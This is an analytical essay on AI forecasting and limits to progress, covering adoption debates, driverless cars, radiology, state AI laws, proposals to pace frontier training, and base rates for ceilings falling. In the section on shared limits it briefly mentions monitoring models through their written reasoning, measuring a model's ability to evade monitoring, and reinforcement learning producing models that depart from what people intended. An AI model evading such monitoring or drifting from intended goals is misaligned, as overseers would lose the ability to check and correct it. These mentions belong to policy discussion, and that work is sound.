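Forecasts of AI's eventual effect on productivity depend on how much adoption they assume. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied three numbers: the share of work exposed to AI (about 20 percent), the share of that work that would be profitable to automate within ten years (23 percent) and the average cost saving (14.4 percent). This gives a 0.66 percent increase in total factor productivity after ten years. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision and reflects what it cost to build such systems at the time. If all the exposed work became worth automating, the same calculation would give 2.9 percent. The executives in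 Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent in three years.

### The case for slow diffusion

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology that will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use those products and changing work to benefit from them, and they expect each stage to move at its own speed. They cite David's factories as an example of the last stage.

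They argue mainly that people and institutions can change only so fast, and that safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, the hospital-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders checked it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors had already noticed. Finding such faults takes trials in real hospitals, which better algorithms do not necessarily shorten. Licensing and liability rules add further delay.

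They also distrust the headline adoption figures. Two in five American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but it assisted at most a few percent of working hours. The objection was fair and still applies, because surveys count the executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week as users.

### When AI does some of the adapting

Unlike an electric motor, AI can help a firm reorganize around it by writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, drafting new procedures, training staff and answering their questions at any hour. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that today's models need a lot of tedious work before they are useful to a firm, but that a sufficiently capable one could join as a "drop-in remote worker", reading the documents and using the same computer programs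 as everybody else. Firms might even do better to wait for such a model than to rebuild their processes around weaker ones, in which case adoption would be slow at first and then jump suddenly.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further and thinks slow diffusion is mostly an excuse for AI's missing abilities. Companies hire strangers all the time and expect them to be useful within months. An AI with a good employee's skills should be easier to bring on, since it can read all of a firm's files in minutes and the firm can copy it once it has learned the job. If companies are not hiring AI in large numbers, he thinks the most likely reason is that it cannot yet do the job.

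Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work support that. Its researchers know the models well and face no regulator, yet even the newest models fell short of their standard for an employee, so the limit was mainly capability rather than adoption.

Even with better models, people would still have to do some of the adapting. Someone has to agree to close a department, explain what is missing from the records and take the blame for errors. If adapting to a technology takes 20 years at human speed, and AI does a share s of the work ten times as fast before people do the rest at the old pace, the total is 20 × (1 − s + s/10) years.

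| Share of the adapting that AI can do | Years needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One-third | 14 |
| Two-thirds | 8 |
| Nine-tenths | 3.8 |

In the third row, even an infinitely fast AI would leave 6.7 years of work for people. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about s, which probably differs a lot between, say, a software company and a hospital.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

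Firms' use of abilities that models have had for years can help show what limited adoption. Language models have been able to summarise documents well since about 2023. If firms are still taking up this use years later, with no better model to prompt them, the need to adapt was holding them back. If use mostly jumps when stronger models come out, the limit was the models' ability. The Census survey cannot show which is true, because it records whether a firm used AI at all, not for what purpose.

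New firms are another test, since they have no old plant or procedures to replace. If reorganisation is the obstacle, they should outperform established competitors that have access to the same models. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use among younger firms, but also among more productive ones, which tend to adopt most things early. Evidence that young firms were gaining market share because of AI would be stronger support for Narayanan and Kapoor.

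The most direct evidence on whether AI can do its own adapting is the amount of human work each installation takes. If a firm needs as many consultants, engineers and months to bring in a 2026 model as it needed for a 2023 model, s is small. A steep fall in that work would support Aschenbrenner's view, especially in industries such as insurance and accounting, where most work already happens on computers but old systems and habits are entrenched.

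Evidence from output will take longer to arrive. The executives' forecast of 1.4 percent covers the three years to early 2029. A gain several times that size, spread across many industries, would be hard to reconcile with change that takes decades. A gain close to the forecast would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it would also fit a J-curve that has not yet turned upward. Output from American factories in 1910 would have looked much the same.

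## Rules and permission: driverless cars, radiology and limits on developers

Narayanan and Kapoor count licensing and liability among the things that will slow the spread of AI. How a missing rule affects progress depends on whether a company needs permission to act. A taxi company that wants to take the drivers out of its cars usually needs a rule that allows it, so it can't do so where lawmakers haven't written one. A company that wants to train a bigger language model has rarely needed permission, so the lack of rules has let it go as fast as money and chips allowed. Extending either trend therefore requires assumptions about the law as well as the technology.

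### Driverless cars: forecasts and rare events

Popular Science's 2018 article *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* collected carmakers' forecasts of when fully driverless cars would arrive, none of which came true on time.

| Company | Forecast year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2018 | Started a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
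| General Motors | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco from 2022 and lost its permits in October 2023 |
| Ford | 2021 | Shut down its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |

Driverless cars had less trouble with ordinary driving than with rare events. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) explains why engineers could not list these events in advance. A car has to stay in its lane before it can encounter windblown trash, and cope with trash before it covers enough miles to meet a fire crew. Hardly anyone predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or that a Cruise car would drive into wet concrete.

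Test cars had a safety driver who took over when something went wrong. In 2018 Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that launching driverless cars in the early 2020s would require these interventions to fall by more than 60 percent every year. Popular Science put the actual fall at 20 percent in some years and single digits in others. Cutting interventions a hundredfold takes 5 years at 60 percent a year, 21 years at 20 percent and 55 years at 8 percent.

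### Proving that a car is safe

Even a car that drives well is hard to certify, because fatal crashes are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the difficulty in 2016. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car's death rate is p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than people, a company needs enough clean miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent at the human rate:

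n = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred driverless test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to show that they are safe. A company can't do this before it launches a service, so regulators have to decide on weaker evidence.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide enough data sooner to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. It reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the gap is too big to explain by small choices in the method.

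### Permits and liability

California and Arizona offer a rough test of how much the law mattered. California's 2014 rules covered only test cars with a person in the driver's seat, so companies could not get a permit for an empty car until new rules took effect in April 2018. Arizona welcomed driverless cars and required little paperwork. Waymo began testing them near Phoenix in 2017 but did not open driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. The obstacles in Arizona were the technology and Waymo's own caution.

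Regulators' permission mattered more once driverless cars worked. In August 2023 a California regulator let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Within weeks the state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

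Liability rules also assumed a driver. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. A car with nobody in the driver's seat has no safety driver to charge. California police could not ticket a driverless car for a traffic violation until July 2026, when a new law let them send a notice to the company. Britain passed a law in 2024 that makes the company behind an approved self-driving system responsible for how it drives, but the government planned to bring the law fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

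### Driverless service in late 2026

By September 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish the size of its local fleets, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles.

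*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. That is roughly one ride a day for every 770 Californians, which is a real business but a tiny part of the state's traffic. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive.

Where the law allows driverless taxis, Waymo now decides how quickly to expand its service. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes how the company began service in Dallas for people on an interest list in February, carried nearly 150,000 of them and opened to everyone in August. Freeway rides had to wait for further tests. Elsewhere, the law still determines whether Waymo can operate. None of its 14 cities is in the Northeast. In early 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside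 New York City because the legislature did not support it.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that within five years deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, though he added that it might take ten.

American hospitals instead kept training and hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4 percent more than the year before, and that radiologists' average income had risen 48 percent since 2015, to $520,000. The Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, although it was using hundreds of AI models. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised roughly 1,000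 AI products for radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The first obstacle was technical. Most products look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. The products also did worse on images from hospitals they hadn't been trained on. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new images from the same systems and 0.82 on images from a third. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at one of them, so it could improve its predictions by recognizing the hospital instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

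General-purpose models are closing the technical gap with radiologists. In a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent and GPT-5 30 percent. Google's Gemini 3, released about two months later, scored 51 percent.

The law is a separate obstacle. The FDA cleared most of these products to help a doctor, and it holds products that work alone to a higher standard. Federal rules also require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Europe has been more permissive, and in 2022 it approved a Lithuanian company's program that reports on normal chest X-rays without a doctor. That approval has not led any radiology department to replace its radiologists, which suggests that the American rules were not the only obstacle.

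Whether medical software gets used often depends as much on payment as on permission. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays a doctor for reading a scan and usually pays nothing extra for software. It made an exception for an older kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. After the extra payments began, use of the software rose from about 5 percent of mammograms in 2001 to about three-quarters by 2008. A 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms by Constance Lehman and colleagues found that the software had not made the readings more accurate.

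Sweden had a different reason to adopt AI, because two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, AI picked out the cases that needed a second reader. Radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do and found 29 percent more cancers. American clinics usually have one reader per mammogram, so the same software can't save them that work unless the law lets it replace that reader.

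Radiologists would still have plenty to do if software could read images perfectly. Researchers in Vancouver found in 2013 that radiologists spent only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on things like supervising scans and talking to other doctors. If reading took no time at all, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 times, as many patients. Hospitals could absorb that increase by ordering more scans. Hinton's forecast was partly right about reading images but wrong about the job as a whole, and I think that was most of its error.

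### State laws on AI developers

Developers of large models have faced far fewer rules than carmakers or hospitals. Three state laws began to change that. The details of the first two come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the third from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
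| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is small next to Anthropic's compute bill of nearly $40 billion a year.

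The three laws make companies write down their own safety rules and tell the government when something goes wrong, but none of them sets a ceiling on what a model can do. California came closer to setting one in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

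SB 53 also relies on training compute, which is becoming a less useful measure of a model's capability. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were finding other ways to improve their models. Anthropic's figure for most of its 2026 models is less than 10^26 operations. If that figure includes everything the law counts, some of the best models in the world fall below California's threshold.

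Federal law could tighten or remove these limits. The newsletter *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* backs a White House proposal to override state laws that restrict AI development, arguing that one badly designed state law could hold back the whole country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

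### Proposals for shared limits

AI companies have proposed stricter limits than the states have. On September 29, 2026, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

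In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a level of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, and not go below it until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible condition for going lower is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. At the pace METR measured for 2026, loss falls by 0.02, the width of that range, in about seven weeks, so setting the limit slightly too high or too low would make little difference to the timing.

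Comparing companies is harder because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one model scores 0.90, an equally good model whose tokenizer produces 30 percent more tokens from the same text would score 0.69, inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

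Kaplan welcomed the proposal on December 4 but had three objections to relying on loss, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

- Because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong.
- Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

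Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking these would address the gap, but each is harder to measure than loss, and developers would have to agree on the tests.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of the second objection. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would easily catch that trick but would probably miss a subtler one. They still support the proposal because a flawed shared limit could be improved later.

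### Slower progress or slower release

A rule that delays only the release of a model does little to slow development, since the company can still use the model in its own research. To address this, Amodei calls for laws that set speed limits on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), although he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on making later models more capable.

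Two weeks is a short delay, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. According to Lotz, Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leaders are seldom more than a few months apart.

A limit on loss would slow capability for a while, but companies would keep finding better methods and buying chips, and they could use everything at once when the limit ended. OpenAI's loss record may already show this pattern, if gw is right about the company's backlog. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which would make a limit on loss much less useful.

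Limiting the compute that goes into development would be more direct. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work, and that auditors check how the chips are used. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate depends on their model of how AI speeds up research, which is still in dispute.

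All of these proposals need enforcement, because a voluntary limit can end as soon as one competitor ignores it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear power shows that a ceiling linked to regulation can last for decades. Utilities ordered reactors rapidly in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but cancelled every one they ordered after 1973 and then ordered no more until 2008. Nuclear power has supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity since around 1990.

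People who blame regulation point to the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". If a reactor becomes cheaper to run, its owner can reasonably afford more protection, so savings tend to lead to new requirements. They also cite Jessica Lovering and colleagues, who found in 2016 that construction costs fell over time in South Korea but rose in the United States.

But utilities had other reasons to stop ordering reactors. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, and growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Interest rates also rose, which raised the cost of plants that took ten years to build. Orders had mostly stopped before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Costs were also climbing before the accident, but regulation could still have been a cause, because safety and environmental rules were already multiplying in the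 early 1970s.

In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that safety requirements caused roughly a third of the rise in the cost of reactor containment buildings between 1976 and 2017, and that falling productivity on building sites caused much of the rest. So regulation was a substantial cause but probably not the main one, at least for containment buildings.

Nuclear regulators could refuse a licence before construction started, a power that the new AI laws do not give anyone. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a reactor, so a government could require a licence for the biggest training runs. Better training methods are much harder to license, because a small team can develop them on ordinary equipment and other countries can copy them.

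Lifting a rule may not bring an industry back quickly. Regulators licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, and the second began commercial operation only in April 2024. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. American companies had gone a generation without building reactors, so they had to train workers and find suppliers again.

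## The cases compared: what they share and where they differ

Few of the ceilings in AI's history have held as long as nuclear power's share of American electricity, which has been about a fifth since around 1990. The table lists the ten cases by the date of the claim. Where a case contained several ceilings, the row gives the most debated one.

| Claim | What was limited | Source of the limit | Lifted? | By what | Binding next |
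|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1960 | Translating as well as a person | Knowledge that people had to write by hand | Yes for major languages, from 2016 | Learning from text | Text in small languages |
| Perceptrons and search, 1969 and 1973 | One-layer networks; trying every move | Mathematics | No, but other methods got round both by 1986 and 1997 | Backpropagation; selective search | Data and compute |
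| Image and speech recognition, about 2010 | Accuracy on standard tests | Mainly compute, plus labelled images and training methods | Yes, 2011–12 | Graphics chips, ImageNet | Hardware for larger networks |
| Driverless cars and radiology, 2016–18 | Machines working without a professional | Rare events, proof of safety, law, payment | Partly: driverless taxis in 14 US cities by 2026 | Better driving, permits | Permission elsewhere |
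| Training budgets, 2018–22 | Growth of the largest training runs | Cost | Partly: growth slowed from tenfold to about fivefold a year | Revenue and investors | Electricity and chips |
| Skilled researchers, 2020 | Speed of research | Ideas that get harder to find | Partly, since late 2025 | AI that writes code | Judgment, perhaps compute |
| Training text, 2022 | Good text, expected to run out in 2024 | A narrow count of usable text | Yes, 2023–24 | Filtered web pages, repetition | Perhaps the whole stock of text |
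| Pretraining, 2022 and 2024 | Gains from larger models | Price of running them | Yes, 2026 | New base models; the cause is in dispute | Not yet clear |
| Adoption, 2025 | AI's effect on output | Reorganising work, missing abilities | Not yet | | |
| Fitted S-curve, February 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | A curve through 15 points | Yes, before the paper came out | Reasoning training | Tasks long enough to test models |

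People got past six of these ceilings. Three have loosened, and the one on adoption is still in place. Taken alone, that record would encourage people to expect that other limits won't last.

### Sound results, stretched

The most common mistake was to apply a sound result about one method to all methods. Minsky and Papert's theorem covers networks with one layer of adjustable weights, but many readers applied it to neural networks in general. Bar-Hillel was right that nobody could write down everything a translator knows, but he concluded from this that machines would never translate well. Epoch AI's first forecast about text counted only the kinds of text that developers were using in 2022.

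Optimists made the same mistake in the other direction, inferring too much from partial success. Carmakers saw test cars handle ordinary roads and forecast cars that could handle all conditions. Hinton generalized from AI reading scans to AI doing a radiologist's whole job.

Two cases don't fit the pattern of a sound result stretched too far. The people who thought training would become too expensive were right to focus on the growth of the largest runs, which did slow, but they were wrong about how much companies would spend. The S-curve of 2026 was based on only 15 points, which left its ceiling almost undetermined, so there was no sound result to stretch.

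### Dates that depended on one number

In several forecasts, changing one assumption greatly changed the predicted date or price. The training run that Thompson and colleagues estimated at $100 billion would cost $340 million if the exponent were 7 instead of 14. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence are also too unstable to be much use for planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in the latest large survey of experts is 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

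Opinion about the near term can change even faster. Until the press reports of November 2024, most of the industry expected scaling to continue, according to *Is AI progress slowing down?* by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor.

The forecast of when text will run out is less fragile, because even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date by less than three years.

### How quickly ceilings fell

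Google's neural network for translation came 56 years after Bar-Hillel's verdict on machine translation, and backpropagation came 17 years after *Perceptrons*. The plateau in image recognition and the forecast shortage of text each lasted about two years. The two recent ceilings were shorter-lived than the older ones, but this may not mean that ceilings now fall faster in general.

Ceilings may be falling faster than they used to, but the dates can't establish it. A ceiling announced in 2022 has had only four years to fall, so any from that year that have fallen did so quickly. Those that will take longer are still standing, and nobody yet knows which they are. A fair comparison would need the share of ceilings announced in the 1960s that fell within four years. Neither of the two oldest ceilings in the table did.

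The last column is more informative. In four rows, the next constraint was, or may turn out to be, hardware or the power to run it. Modern AI methods turn more compute into better results, so removing another obstacle usually leaves people wanting more chips. Translation differed because extra chips don't produce text in a language that few people write.

### The speed of passenger aircraft

Some ceilings in other technologies have held. The Boeing 707 cruised at 525 knots in the 1960s. According to the MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the airliners of 2009 cruised at 480 to 510 knots. The engineer Mark Drela explains in the article that going faster burns more fuel per passenger. Modern engines save fuel by moving a lot of air slowly through a very wide front fan, and they work best at lower speeds. A slower aircraft's wings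 can be swept back less, which makes the aircraft lighter and cheaper. According to Travelnews, the ceiling was still in place in 2025, when a long-haul jet often took longer than a Boeing 747 had in the 1970s.

Concorde broke the ceiling on airliner speed, carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it served a small, expensive market, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. When it retired, passengers were limited to subsonic airliners again. So even after engineers build a machine that exceeds a limit, the limit can still hold for almost everybody if few customers will pay what the machine costs to run.

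Part of the legal barrier may now be removed. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, reports that in June the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the 1973 American ban with a noise standard. The new standard may not change much for ordinary passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2024 that blaming regulation for slow aircraft was at best oversimplified, since airliners cruise well below the speed of sound to save fuel.

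In "AI Scaling Myths," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared progress in language models to the trends in aircraft speeds and processor clock speeds. Both trends stopped suddenly, and "the trendline itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau." That is a good argument against trusting a trend, but it doesn't help predict when one will end. They also thought developers might already be done with scaling, and doubted that anyone was using, or could use, synthetic text to increase the volume of training data. Within two years, the developers of Trinity Large had generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

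Chips are an example of the opposite error. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a LessWrong post, revisits its writer's earlier argument that physical limits left chips plenty of room to improve. The leading chip in the earlier post was Apple's M1. Four years later, the next major manufacturing process had raised transistor density by only about 35 percent, while doubling every two years would have quadrupled it.

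### What people remember

The ten cases overrepresent ceilings that turned out to be wrong, because people write about those for the good story they make and rarely go back to a limit that held. This is a form of survivorship bias in which the ceilings that survived are the ones that tend to be forgotten.

In reply to Tim Lee's claim that people routinely underrate new technology, Mother Jones (2016) argued that "we tend to remember anything that became big" and forget the things that were rightly disparaged. Bar-Hillel is a good example. He is famous for his mistaken forecast about translation, but he also dismissed the idea of a universal encyclopedia written by hand, and he gets little credit for that even though decades of work on Cyc bore him out.

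Lists of famous wrong predictions include some optimistic ones. Quartz's list includes the 1954 prediction by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". The cost of nuclear electricity has remained a ceiling for more than seventy years.

Even in mathematics, where AI has recently removed ceilings quickly, its success looks more limited once the failures are counted. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in one day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, so the model completely solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. That is still a remarkable number of theorems, but the roughly 3,600 problems without published results got far less attention.

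### A yearly chance of removal

One way to handle all this is to give each ceiling a yearly chance of removal. If the chance is 10 percent, the ceiling survives a given year with probability 0.9 and survives ten years with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35. It is therefore gone within ten years with probability

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

The hard part is estimating the chance that a ceiling is removed in a given year. If that chance is the same for every ceiling and every year, the best estimate is the number of ceilings removed divided by the sum of the years each ceiling stood.

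Five AI ceilings that fell give a starting point:

- translation, 56 years
- training networks with several layers, 17 years
- image recognition, 2 years
- the supply of good text, 2 years
- the pretraining plateau, about 1 year

The five ceilings that were removed stood for a combined 78 years, which gives a removal rate of 5/78, or 6.4 percent a year. Three ceilings that held add 114 years and no removals: processor clock speeds (22 years since 2004), airliner speeds (56 years since 1970, leaving out Concorde) and nuclear power's share of American electricity (36 years since 1990).

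| Ceilings counted | Removed | Total years standing | Yearly chance of removal | Chance of removal within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that fell | 5 | 78 | 6.4% | 48% |
| The same five, plus three that held | 5 | 192 | 2.6% | 23% |

Adding three more ceilings cuts the yearly chance by more than half, and anyone could think of others. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how thoroughly someone has searched for limits that the news didn't cover.

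Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a larger sample of conjectures from Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and settled. The unsolved share halved every 117 years, a decline of about 0.6 percent a year, which implies a 6 percent chance that a conjecture is solved within ten years. Memory also distorts this sample. People may remember an old conjecture because it was solved, which makes the rate look too high, or because it was very hard, which makes it look too low.

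A deeper problem with the calculation is that ceilings aren't all equally likely to fall, so a ceiling's age is evidence that it is real. Suppose half of them can never fall and the other half have a 10 percent chance of falling each year. A new ceiling then has a 33 percent chance of falling within ten years. One that has already stood for ten years has a 74 percent chance of being permanent and only a 17 percent chance of falling in the next ten.

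This evidence is weak, though. By the same arithmetic, someone in 2000 would have been 98.5 percent sure that human-quality machine translation was impossible, but Google's network came close to it sixteen years later.

The chance also changes from year to year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. At Bergal's rate, about 24 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model tried would be solved each year. The model fully solved nearly ten times as many in a single release. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is rough.

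A single invention can remove many ceilings at once, as graphics chips did for images and speech around 2012. Treating ceilings as independent therefore makes future progress look too steady. Ceilings will be removed in short bursts, separated by long periods with little change.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them at length.

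| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra; beyond dispute by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
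| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened |

Their evidence was thin, and Simon admitted that examples were "still very few". He mentioned a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs of known theorems, one that played a fair game of checkers and several that played chess at a basic level. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words meant.

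Simon never backed down from his predictions. Asked about them in 1998, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress, at least in chess and theorem proving. But the chess prediction came true thirty years late and the theorem prediction at least twenty-nine years late, so a laboratory that had budgeted for success by 1967 would have run out of money.

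Bar-Hillel published his near-proof about translation three years after Simon's talk, and both knew the same machines. Simon expected too much progress within ten years, while Bar-Hillel set a permanent limit that was too low.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast dangers to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions to have answers. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

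| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

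Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts helped a lot, but even the combined forecast did not clearly beat the trend. The institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well. The rules would have done much worse on a test of sudden breaks.

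### Bits and hardware

Earlier studies of forecasts found a split similar to the one between AI and climate technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior army scientists to score 81 forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. Overall accuracy was quite high, but it differed strongly between technologies that gather or process information and those that act physically on the world. They also cite Albright's study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the computing and communication forecasts were right, compared with less than half in every other field.

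Kott and Perconti used a generous test: they counted a technology as a success if a working system existed anywhere in the world, even as an experiment, and scorers could give partial credit. Fye and colleagues, whom they cite, tested whether the event happened close to the predicted year, and only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead passed. Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting what will exist than when it will exist.

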